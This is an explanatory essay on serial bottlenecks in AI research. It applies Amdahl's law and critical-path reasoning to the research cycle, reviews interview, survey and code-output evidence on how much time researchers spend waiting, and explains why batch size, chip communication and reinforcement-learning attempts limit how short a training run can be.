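# Serial bottlenecks in AI research: delays that faster thinking cannot shorten

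## The research cycle and the limit set by its slowest steps

In AI research, a serial bottleneck is a step that must finish before the next one can start, and that takes about the same time no matter how fast the researchers think or how many of them there are. The usual example is a training run, in which computer chips adjust the numbers inside a model over days, weeks or months. Researchers have always had to wait for their runs, but the wait now gets attention of its own because AI companies hand much of the other work to AI systems, which can work faster than people and be copied as many times as a company's chips allow. If that other work comes to take almost no time while training runs take as long as before, the runs will limit how fast research can go.

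Some researchers expect automated AI research to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one sooner, until years of progress fit into months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, name four frictions that could hold this back: new ideas get harder to find, chips and data run short, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes simply take time. They say they have no direct evidence of how much the last one matters. The biggest such delay appears to be the training run, which can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers it very unlikely that the time between rounds of improvement can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If every round improved AI by the same factor, progress would keep compounding, but a minimum time per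 round would cap its growth rate.

### One turn of the cycle

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, and their accounts fit a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if the easy passages came first. She decides whether the question is worth a month of work. Then she designs two training runs that differ only in the order of the text, chooses a model size, and fixes the measure of success beforehand. She writes the code that sorts the text, changes the training program to accept it, and debugs her changes. (One of Owen's interviewees estimated about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method.) The two models then train for some days, and she compares the results. If the sorted text helped a little, her next question may be whether it would help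 a bigger model.

Choosing, designing, coding and analysing count as thought because they take as long as somebody needs to read, reason and type. Running an experiment is mostly waiting. The division is rough, since coding includes short waits for trial runs and running includes some thought from whoever monitors it. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), an inventory of more than sixty research tasks, includes watching runs for trouble and keeping large clusters of chips working in its "Run" category. A monitor who thinks faster catches faults sooner but cannot shorten a run that has none.

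The thinking steps also take very unequal amounts of time. Owen's interviewees said that forming hypotheses is vital but quick, and that engineering and debugging take up most of their time. That slower work is also what AI systems have taken over first. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

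### More workers, faster workers, better judgement

Chan and colleagues expect automation to make the research workforce larger, smarter and faster. These three improvements act on different parts of the research cycle.

Faster workers shorten every step of thought and leave the run alone. That is the simple case.

More workers help when the work can be divided. Ten people can analyse ten slices of a result at once, and ten teams can pursue ten different questions. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. They divide this by the roughly half a million tokens an AI agent produces on a task that would take a researcher a day, which gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. But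 Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory whose owner wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers with today's tools could do that, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, with each round building on the last.

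Better judgement, which researchers often call research taste, does little to shorten each step, but it reduces the number of cycles a discovery takes because someone with good taste runs fewer uninformative experiments. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics distinguished having an idea from carrying it out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. One participant said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable. If so, there is a lot to gain from choosing ideas well, but it is less clear how much of that gain is achievable, since experimental results are noisy and the best human researchers already choose quite well.

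*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. They imagined that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee, each copy with the same skills as the original but thinking 30 times faster. This would multiply labour by 900 without improving skill or judgement. The interviewees thought that design, coding and analysis would speed up or improve, but most named the running time of experiments as the main thing that would not.

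### How long one run takes, and how many runs fit

Suppose a company has enough chips for one seven-day training run at a time, then doubles its number of chips. It can do two runs side by side and have two results after seven days, or it can spread a single run over all the chips to finish it sooner. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because each training step starts from the outcome of the step before, and the chips spend more of their time passing results to one another as more are added.

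The number of runs the chips can complete in a month is a throughput limit, and the time one run takes is a latency limit. In Trammell's terms, more computing power allows more streams of experiments, but compressing a single stream takes a technical advance such as faster chips.

People mix the two up, I suspect mostly because

 both feel like waiting to the person who waits. Most of Forethought's interviewees talked about runtime, which is latency. One of them pointed out that a backlog of runs was already waiting for chips, which is throughput. A researcher whose run spends three days in the queue and seven on the chips gets her answer after ten days. Twice the chips may do away with the three days, and will do little for the seven once the run is already spread as widely as is useful.

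Faster thinking makes the queue longer. A researcher who needs a week to prepare each week-long run uses her chips half of the time. If she thinks 30 times faster, she has the next run ready within six hours and needs the chips almost constantly. Thirty copies of her, all thinking at that speed, would be ready to start 30 runs every seven days and a few hours. She used to start one every fourteen days, so demand for runs would grow about 58-fold. With a fixed stock of chips, most of those runs would never start. The company would hit its throughput limit long before every copy had reached the latency limit.

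### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic for a process that speeds up only in part comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the enthusiasm for machines built from many processors. About 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs went on managing data, which he called housekeeping, and this part seemed to have to run in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve it, he thought, but would hardly cut it to a third. However many processors shared the rest, then, the whole job could go only five to seven times faster. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name is

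S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose faster work can shorten a share p of the original time, and that this share gets faster by a factor of k. If the original time counts as 1, the part 1 − p stays the same and the part p shrinks to p/k, so the overall speed-up is S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k). As k grows, p/k approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which it never exceeds.

Suppose a 14-day research cycle consists of seven days of thinking and coding and seven days of running experiments, and the thinking and coding become 30 times faster. The division into steps is invented, but it gives most of the working time to coding, as Owen's interviewees did.

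| Step | At human speed | Thinking 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 1 day | 48 minutes |
| Design the experiment | 1 day | 48 minutes |
| Write and debug the code | 4 days | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| Run it | 7 days | 7 days |
| Analyse the result | 1 day | 48 minutes |
| Whole cycle | 14 days | 7.23 days |

With p = 0.5 and k = 30, the speed-up is 1.94. Infinitely fast thought would shorten the cycle to seven days, a speed-up of 2. Most of the gain comes early. Researchers who think three times faster get a speed-up of 1.5, while going from 30 to 300 times faster saves another five hours per cycle.

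The share p matters far more than the speed k, and it varies widely with the kind of experiment. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time, more than anything else, limits small experiments. For a researcher who spends seven days preparing an experiment, the ceiling on the speedup is 15 if the run takes half a day and 1.08 if it takes 90 days.

One can also use the formula backwards. When Forethought asked its interviewees how the 30 fast copies would have affected a big project from their own past, one guessed that it would have gone 50% faster and another guessed ten times faster. With k = 30, these guesses imply that faster work could have shortened about a third of the first project and 93% of the second. These estimates are crude, because the interviewees also took into account that the copies would make fewer mistakes and choose better. Still, a good part of the disagreement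 may reflect how much of each person's project was spent waiting.

Shortening the run also saves a larger share of the cycle when thinking is faster. Halving the seven-day run saves three and a half days at any speed of thought, which is a quarter of the cycle at human speed and nearly half when thinking is 30 times faster.

### The critical path

In Amdahl's formula, the work is a single sequence of steps, but real projects branch. Suppose a team wants to try a new training dataset. Cleaning the data takes four days and adapting the code takes three, and the two jobs can be done at the same time. Both must be finished before a two-day pilot run, which must succeed before a seven-day full run. Writing the tests that will score the finished model takes five days and can be done at any time before the final two days of analysis.

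These steps take 23 days of wall-clock time (elapsed calendar time) if the team does them one after another. With enough people, the project takes 15 days: four for the data, two for the pilot, seven for the full run and two for the analysis. This longest chain of dependent steps is called the critical path. Hiring more people can bring the project below 15 days only if they can shorten a step on that path. The critical path is closely related to the "span" of a computation in theoretical computer science.

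Saving time on tasks off the critical path does not shorten the project. A team that writes its tests in an hour still finishes on day 15. Even on the critical path, a faster task can shorten the project by less than the time saved. If the team cuts the data cleaning from four days to one, the project gets only one day shorter, because everybody then has to wait for the code, which takes three days. If all the thinking goes 30 times faster, the project still takes 9.2 days, nine of which are spent on runs.

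Anthropic has seen a version of this in its own work. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code was being written so quickly that human review became a new bottleneck.

### What the calculation holds fixed

The arithmetic of Amdahl's law is not in dispute, but researchers disagree about whether the law limits the speed of automated research. Applying it to the 14-day cycle requires many assumptions about that cycle.

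One assumption is that every cycle has the same steps, including the same seven-day run. But better software can shorten the run, and a researcher who can predict its result well enough may not need it. New steps can also appear, as the review queue at Anthropic did.

Even human researchers don't follow the steps of the cycle in a fixed order. Owen's interviewees moved back and forth between them, and a strange result in the middle of coding would prompt a new hypothesis and a small experiment to test it. A researcher can also prepare one experiment while another runs, or start five variants at once and see which works. Waiting then delays her only when her next choice depends on the result.

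Finally, the calculation counts every experiment as equally informative. A team whose experiments became twice as informative would learn in one cycle what used to take two, without shortening any step. Combined with the speed-up of 1.94, this would make its progress almost four times as fast. Diminishing returns would slow progress if the easy discoveries come first and each later cycle yields less.

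Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, made a similar objection to treating the size of a job as fixed. He reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, at a time when sceptics took Amdahl's law to mean that few problems would gain even a hundredfold. He explained that people with a bigger machine almost always run a bigger job on it, such as a simulation with a finer grid, instead of finishing the same job sooner. The part that the processors can share grows with the job, while the serial part stays about the same size. He measured speed-up against the time that one processor would have needed for the enlarged job, so his users gained more work in the same time. An AI company with more chips can gain in the same way if it learns more per cycle from bigger or more numerous experiments, but a researcher who needs the result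 of one particular experiment before she can choose the next does not get it any sooner.

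## How much of AI researchers' time is spent waiting for experiments

Forecasting with Amdahl's law requires knowing p, the share of a research project that faster work can shorten. Nobody seems to have measured p for AI research. The available evidence consists of interviews in which researchers guess at the effect of faster thinking, surveys and logs collected for other reasons, and a gap between how much more code Anthropic's staff produce and how much faster the company thinks its research is going. Together, this evidence makes it plausible that waiting matters a lot, but it doesn't provide a value for p.

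### What researchers say

The five interviews by Forethought, held in March 2024 and published a year later, come closest to answering this question. Each interviewee chose a past project that had lasted at least a month and imagined redoing it with 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster. In this scenario, the supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips so that they took none away from research. The interviewees also guessed how long several years' worth of ordinary AI progress would take under these conditions.

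| Interviewee | Speed-up of own past project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in under 4 months, 10 in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 |

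Forethought's summary is that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, with a lot of uncertainty. The interviewees disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. Interviewee 4 expected a tenfold speed-up at first but only about threefold over a decade, while interviewee 5 expected the speed-up to grow.

Most of them saw runtime as the main constraint, but this doesn't show that their projects consisted mostly of waiting. If runs took only a twentieth of the original project, they would take about three-fifths of the shortened project once everything else went 30 times faster. Almost any wait becomes the main constraint if everything else speeds up enough, so the answer is compatible with a very wide range of values for p.

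The interviewees also disagreed about how far the runs themselves could shrink. Interviewee 1 expected that moving experiments to a smaller scale wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project 5% faster, while interviewee 3 expected it to be ten times faster. Their guesses for the speedup from bug-free experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold. So some of the spread in the table probably comes from different hopes for better experiments rather than different memories of waiting. Forethought recruited all five through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

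Owen asked eight interviewees about their working days but did not time their work. Four of them had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in major open-source projects. Interviewees who worked at small scale hardly mentioned running experiments as a separate task, but those directly involved in large-scale runs described it as a serious challenge. One kept a big spreadsheet scheduling planned runs, and another launched batches of experiments and then had to make sure that cluster faults did not stop them.

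Owen's categories for running experiments, which are organising the runs and monitoring them, cover only labour. They leave out the hours when a run needs no attention. His interviewees also estimated how much time they would save if an AI agent could carry out well-defined experiments by itself. One said 60% of their time, and another said hours or days in a project of several months. These estimates describe savings in the researcher's workload, not in the length of the project, because the agent would also have to wait for runs to finish.

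### Surveys and logs

Newer data come mostly from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said that AI tools had made them three times faster, but that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data.

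The survey also asked how respondents divided their working time between activities, but METR did not analyse the answers when it published the results. These answers may be unreliable. When METR screened the responses for quality, the most common problem by far was an impossible division of time, such as activities that added up to 150% or more of the working week. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and in an earlier METR study developers overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points. A survey asking people what fraction of their time they spend waiting would have the same problems.

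Logs don't rely on people's memory. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time people had actually spent. The estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the actual times. But the transcripts cover only tasks that people gave to the agent, so this ratio is closer to k in Amdahl's formula, the speed-up of the work that AI can accelerate, than to p.

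The only itemised timeline is for a hypothetical project. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, ran a two-hour exercise in which three colleagues did their normal jobs while pretending to have AI systems that could handle tasks that would take a person about 200 hours. Most participants guessed that they had got three to five times as much done as they would have with the tools of February 2026. Kwa then sketched a timeline for a future METR study of sabotage by AI systems. In his sketch, the study takes 42 days, and the AI agents work for about eight hours of that time.

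The project consists almost entirely of waiting, but mostly for reviews rather than experiments. By Kwa's durations, reviews inside and outside METR take more than half of the 42 days, while fine-tuning and testing models take 12. METR studies other companies' models, so a team that trains its own would have a different mix. Still, "waiting" in a survey answer could mean waiting for experiments or for reviews.

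### Eight times the code

If experiments hold research back, then at companies where AI does much of the coding, the amount of code should grow much faster than research progresses. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern.

Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, but gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. In March 2026 it also polled 130 employees from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys like these.

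Yet in its system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model in April, Anthropic said that AI's acceleration of its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that the gains were more in engineering than in research judgement. Code output rose from 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter to eight times in the second, after Anthropic had written the card. But even the nearly sixfold increase in the first quarter came with less than a doubling of the pace of progress.

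Waiting for experiments is one explanation. Anthropic says that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how quickly they get the results. The extra code may also be worth less than the old code, and choosing what to try may have become the scarce skill.

### Kwa's estimate from code output

In a METR note of July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's useful output as a whole. His starting point is a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

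Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is the value of the research, C the amount of code, N the amount of everything else the researcher does, and β the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If N stays the same and C grows by a factor of M, then Y grows by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The eightfold increase in code written by Anthropic's staff is more than Amdahl's law would allow. If researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding can only double the number of projects they finish, and therefore the amount of code they write. Either Anthropic's staff have found ways to replace other work with extra code, for instance by building better analysis tools, or much of the extra code does little for research.

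Cobb-Douglas assumes an intermediate degree of substitution between code and other work, so Kwa tried other degrees and found that the uplift hardly changes. If the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5), an eightfold increase in code output means that coding became 23 times faster per hour and researchers now spend 17% of their time on it, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2), coding became 4.8 times faster and takes up 83% of their time, and the uplift is 2.91. METR's interactive chart, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, shows the differences in coding speed and time share cancelling. They cancel because eight happens to be close to the square of e.

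The share of time that went to coding affects the estimate much more. Nobody has measured that share, and Kwa uses one half because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the true share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%.

Kwa raises several other doubts himself:

- AI may write more lines for the same function. In METR's experiment of early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. With a central value of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4.
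- AI may help more with low-stakes code. That assumption alone lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, and together with the correction for wordiness it gives 1.84 to 2.08.
- People produce code that they would never have written by hand and barely need, partly because making it is fun. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

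Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, and that 2.5 is a reasonable central guess. Others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush finds a doubling for a single researcher plausible but objects to inferring so much from one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times and the argument fails. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush's objection seems right as long as only Anthropic can check what the extra code is for.

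An uplift of 2.83 would not contradict the system card, because overall progress also depends on computing power. Under one conversion that Kwa cites, an uplift of 2.83 corresponds to an overall speed-up of 1.77. But the uplift figure doesn't isolate the effect of waiting either, because N includes time spent on experiments along with thinking, writing and meetings.

### Why the share of time spent waiting is not Amdahl's serial share

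Even if a good survey found that AI researchers spend, say, 10% of their working hours waiting for runs, that would not mean research could go ten times faster. It would be a mistake to reach that conclusion by putting 0.1 into Amdahl's formula as the part that cannot be accelerated.

Researchers rarely sit and watch an experiment run. A researcher might have four projects, each repeating a cycle of two days of thinking and six days of running on the chips. While one project runs, she spends two days on each of the other three, and by then the first result is ready. She would record no time spent waiting, even though each project spends three-quarters of its time running on the chips.

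Now let her think 30 times faster. Two days of thought become 1.6 hours, and a cycle takes 6.07 days instead of 8. A question that needs ten experiments in a row, each depending on the last, takes 61 days instead of 80. But because each project now needs her for only 1.6 hours per cycle, she could tend about 91 projects at once. What she gains depends on the chips:

| | Projects | Runs on the chips at a time | Days per cycle | Results in 30 days |
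|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 30 times faster, enough chips for everything | 91 | 90 | 6.07 | 450 |
| 30 times faster, same chips, same projects | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 30 times faster, same chips, one project dropped | 3 | just under 3 | 6.07 | just under 15 |

With the same chips and the same four projects, she gains nothing from thinking faster. Her three slots on the chips were already full, so she spends the time she saves waiting in the queue. If she drops a project, the other three each go about a third faster, but she gets no more results in total. With 30 times as many chips, she gets 30 times as many results, though each project still takes at least six days per cycle. Her gain is therefore a factor of 1, 1.3 or 30, depending on how many chips she has and whether one counts total results or the speed of each project.

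Real researchers would not get to 91 parallel projects. Participants in Kwa's exercise found it hard to keep track of even a few, and he expects people to stop adding projects when switching between them takes too much effort. AIs doing research may have less trouble with this. Human developers already do other work while they wait. METR (2026) reported in February that many of them run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure time per task.

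The share of time spent waiting also changes as coding gets faster. If only the coding in the 14-day cycle, with four days of coding and seven of running, becomes eight times faster, the cycle shrinks to 10.5 days and the run takes up two-thirds of it instead of half. Faster thinking can then speed up research by at most 1.5 times, compared with 2 times before the change. Both limits are correct for their own baselines, but estimates from 2024 and 2026 are easily mixed up. Faster coding can also make waits more noticeable. A researcher who used to write the analysis code while her model trained didn't notice the training time much, but she does when an agent writes that code in ten minutes.

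Researchers may also choose projects that need more code and fewer long runs, now that code is quick to write, or launch more runs because each takes so little work to prepare. In Kwa's model, the share of their time spent coding could have risen to 83% or fallen to 17%, and the code count alone isn't enough to determine which.

Some of the waiting may be for chips to become available, which is a throughput limit. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that computing power for experiments, not the number of researchers, constrains AI companies. If it is right, a bigger cluster or fewer projects competing for it would eliminate many of the days that researchers lose. Researchers also wait for colleagues, but a two-day wait for an answer would shrink if the colleague thought faster too.

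### What a good measurement would record

Owen suggests recording researchers' screens to find out how they spend their time, and METR (2026) plans to combine questionnaires with time-use studies. Either would improve on guesses about coding's share of the working day. But as the woman with four projects shows, even a perfect record of a researcher's time can miss the waiting entirely, so measuring it requires tracking the experiment instead.

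For each experiment, the record would need the times at which somebody decided to run it, finished the code, submitted the job, got the chips, received the result and looked at it. The software that assigns jobs to chips usually logs when each job was submitted, started and finished. The time between submission and start is queueing, and the time between start and finish is the run. If a result goes unread for two days because the researcher is busy with another project, faster thinking would shorten that delay, even though the experiment's own project is stalled.

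The record would also need to show whether the researcher could have started each experiment without the results of earlier ones, which no scheduler records. Ten runs over two months might be independent tries that a bigger cluster could have finished in a week, or a chain in which every result decided the next step. Researchers would have to note this when they submit a job, since they are likely to remember the project afterwards as more orderly than it was. With the dependencies and the times, one could find a project's critical path and work out how long it would have taken if all the thinking had been instantaneous.

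Small experiments and large runs need separate figures, because Owen's interviewees described very different work at the two scales. The figures should also track the same teams over time as coding agents improve. A company could distinguish latency from throughput by giving some randomly chosen projects priority in the queue for a few months. If those projects finish much sooner and the others are delayed by about as much, then the researchers were mostly waiting for each other's runs.

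## Why a large training run cannot be made arbitrarily short

A large training run takes weeks or months even if its chips are available immediately and someone reads the result as soon as it arrives. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start out random. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its prediction for each token with the actual next token, and calculates which way to change every parameter to improve the predictions. Researchers call this set of directions the gradient. The program then moves all the parameters a little in those directions, which completes one training step, and goes on to the next batch.

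The gradient depends on the current parameters, so no step can start before the previous one has finished. Chips could process the last batch of text at the same time as the first, but they would have to use an untrained model, and the resulting gradient would be almost useless for improving a nearly finished one. Because of this property, which Trammell calls serial depth, the duration of a run is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step.

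Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, using 16 million per step. The run takes 937,500 steps. If each step takes five seconds, the run lasts 54 days, provided nothing interrupts it. The company can shorten the run by taking fewer steps or by making each step faster, but both have limits.

### Fewer steps with larger batches

If the company doubles the batch to 32 million tokens and also doubles the number of chips, each step still takes about five seconds but the run needs half as many steps, so it ends after 27 days. This works as long as one step on 32 million tokens improves the model as much as two steps on 16 million.

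McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why this eventually fails. A batch is a sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text. With a small batch the noise dominates, and doubling the batch gives a much better direction. With a very large batch the estimate is already close to the truth, and more text hardly changes it. They found that the number of steps S and the amount of data D that a model needs to reach a given quality roughly satisfy

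(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

Here S_min is the number of steps the model would need with unlimited batch size, and D_min is the amount of data it would need with very small batches. The critical batch size is D_min/S_min. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data.

| Batch size | Steps | Data |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 times the minimum | 1.1 times the minimum |
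| The critical size | 2 times the minimum | 2 times the minimum |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 times the minimum | 11 times the minimum |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and requires 1.8 times as much data. Another tenfold increase removes less than half of the remaining steps but multiplies the data, and with it the chip time, by 5.5.

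McCandlish and colleagues also proposed predicting the critical batch size from how much the gradient varies between examples. In eight kinds of task, this gave the right order of magnitude. But Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the prediction was several orders of magnitude too low for two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They instead measured the critical size directly. They trained copies of a partly trained model on another 2 billion tokens, each with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch that left the loss (the model's prediction error) no more than 0.01 worse. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 16.8 million tokens for both models. So they trained a model with small batches at first and doubled the batch size twice during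 training. This took 43% fewer steps than the original run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues trained hundreds of models for *Power Lines* (2025) and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. If so, the number of steps at the critical size also grows with the square root. A run on 100 times as much text could use batches ten times as large, but would still have ten times as many steps. This doesn't clearly match the levelling-off that Merrill and colleagues saw, and they leave open whether the two findings agree. Merrill and colleagues also define the critical size differently, as the largest batch that does almost no harm, whereas a run at Bergsma and colleagues' critical size needs twice the minimum data.

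Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula that separates the effect of the batch from the effect of the steps:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps, and the other letters are constants. An unlimited batch makes the term with M vanish but leaves C/K^γ as it was. According to this formula, then, a model of a given size cannot reach a given loss in fewer than a certain number of steps, however many chips share the work. (The formula is only approximate. On one of his two sets of runs the constant E came out near zero, which would mean that a perfect model could predict text without any error.)

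Schaipp also derived the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text. For 15 trillion tokens, his formula gives about 19 million tokens per step, while a formula he lists from the Chinese company DeepSeek gives about 100 million. With enough chips to keep each step at five seconds, the run would take 46 days at the smaller batch size and 9 days at the larger. Neither figure is very reliable, because both extrapolate the formulas far beyond the runs they were based on. But they show how much the length of a run depends on the best batch size, which researchers have measured mostly on small models.

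The critical batch size also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), the newer optimiser Muon still works well at batch sizes where the standard one, AdamW, starts to waste data. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) puts Muon's critical batch size at or above AdamW's, though in its tests on a 320-million-parameter model, smaller batches still gave a lower final loss with every optimiser. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached nearly the same loss, within 0.004, whether the batch had 256,000 or 2 million tokens. The larger batch cuts the run from about 40,000 steps to about 5,000. Finding better optimisers is ordinary AI research, so automated researchers might raise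 the critical batch size further.

Companies can also shorten a run by training a smaller model on more text. Bergsma and colleagues compared a model of 610 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with one of 266 million parameters, trained on 80. With large batches, the smaller model took less time and less computation to train. Its larger total amount of text raised its critical batch size, and each token required less computation.

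### Faster steps with more chips

The other way to shorten the run is to spread each step over more chips. Each chip can take a slice of the batch, a slice of every layer of the model, or a few of the layers. In every case the chips have to exchange results, and the more chips share a step, the less arithmetic each has to do between exchanges. With enough chips, they spend most of their time waiting for data.

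The work within each step is also sequential. Each layer of a model works on the output of the one before, and the gradient calculation then goes through the layers in reverse. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how fast a step could run with unlimited chips. They assumed a model with 100 blocks of layers, which has to do 400 matrix multiplications one after another in each step. Even a tiny multiplication took 4.5 microseconds on an A100, a common AI chip, and they allowed 9 microseconds to include the delay of sending data between chips. At that speed, each step would take at least 3.6 milliseconds.

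At 3.6 milliseconds per step, the 54-day run would take 56 minutes. To get close to that, the company would need at least 1,400 times as many chips, and moving data between chips would slow the run down long before the company reached that number.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore asked a more practical question, namely how large a run can be if it has to finish in three months. Their best guess is that chips start to lose a lot of efficiency beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of computation). This was about a hundred times the largest run at the time. Beyond roughly 10^31 FLOP, the delays make a three-month run impossible with any number of chips. These figures assume:

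- batches of 4 million tokens
- 100 blocks of layers
- 20 training tokens per parameter
- H100 chips, the successor to the A100, that never fail

The estimates are very sensitive to these assumptions because the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size. Batches of 16 million tokens, close to what Merrill and colleagues measured, would raise the limits about 16-fold. If the batch size could grow with computation as fast as DeepSeek's researchers have claimed, efficient runs could reach 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. They expect smaller gains from hardware, since cutting all the delays to a tenth, which may be the most that anything like present technology allows, would raise the limits at most 100-fold.

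Their formula can also be used to estimate how short a given run could be. With 20 tokens per parameter, the model in the 54-day example has 750 billion parameters and takes about 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The formula implies that H100s could do this efficiently in a little over a day, using about 40 times as many chips as the 54-day run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think their run sizes could be off by a factor of 10 or 100, which makes this duration uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10. Even a run ten times as long would take well under 54 days.

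So a run of this size takes months mostly because the company has a limited number of chips, which is a throughput limit. Latency sets a much shorter minimum duration, but that minimum rises as models grow. The shortest efficient duration increases with the square root of the computation, so a run 100 times as large would need about two weeks, unless the batch size also grew.

### Reinforcement learning

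After learning from text, most language models go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Each training step needs finished attempts from a recent version of the model, so it takes at least as long as an attempt. Each attempt is also sequential, since the model produces one token after another and often has to wait for a program to run before continuing.

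One slow attempt can delay a whole update. Suppose each update uses 1,000 attempts at programming tasks. Nearly all of them take ten minutes, but one in a thousand takes two hours. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one slow attempt. If the program waits for every attempt to finish, most updates take two hours, and most of the chips sit idle for 110 minutes of each one. With 4,000 attempts per update, the chance rises to 98%. Larger batches reduce the number of updates here too, but they make each update more likely to have to wait for a slow attempt.

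Tasks on which every attempt takes a long time are a bigger problem. If an attempt takes a day and the checker can only score finished work, 100 successive updates take 100 days, no matter how many chips the company has. Companies may still want to train on such tasks. The blogger Sean Goedecke suspects that AI agents recently got much better at extended work because they were trained on longer and longer attempts.

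When gradients are noisier, training benefits from larger batches, which can shorten a run somewhat. A company with enough chips can run far more attempts in parallel and make fewer but better updates. McCandlish and colleagues predicted that gradients would be noisier in complex reinforcement learning, because the environment is unpredictable and a single score at the end leaves it unclear which of many actions earned it. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 learned from batches of more than a million moments of play.

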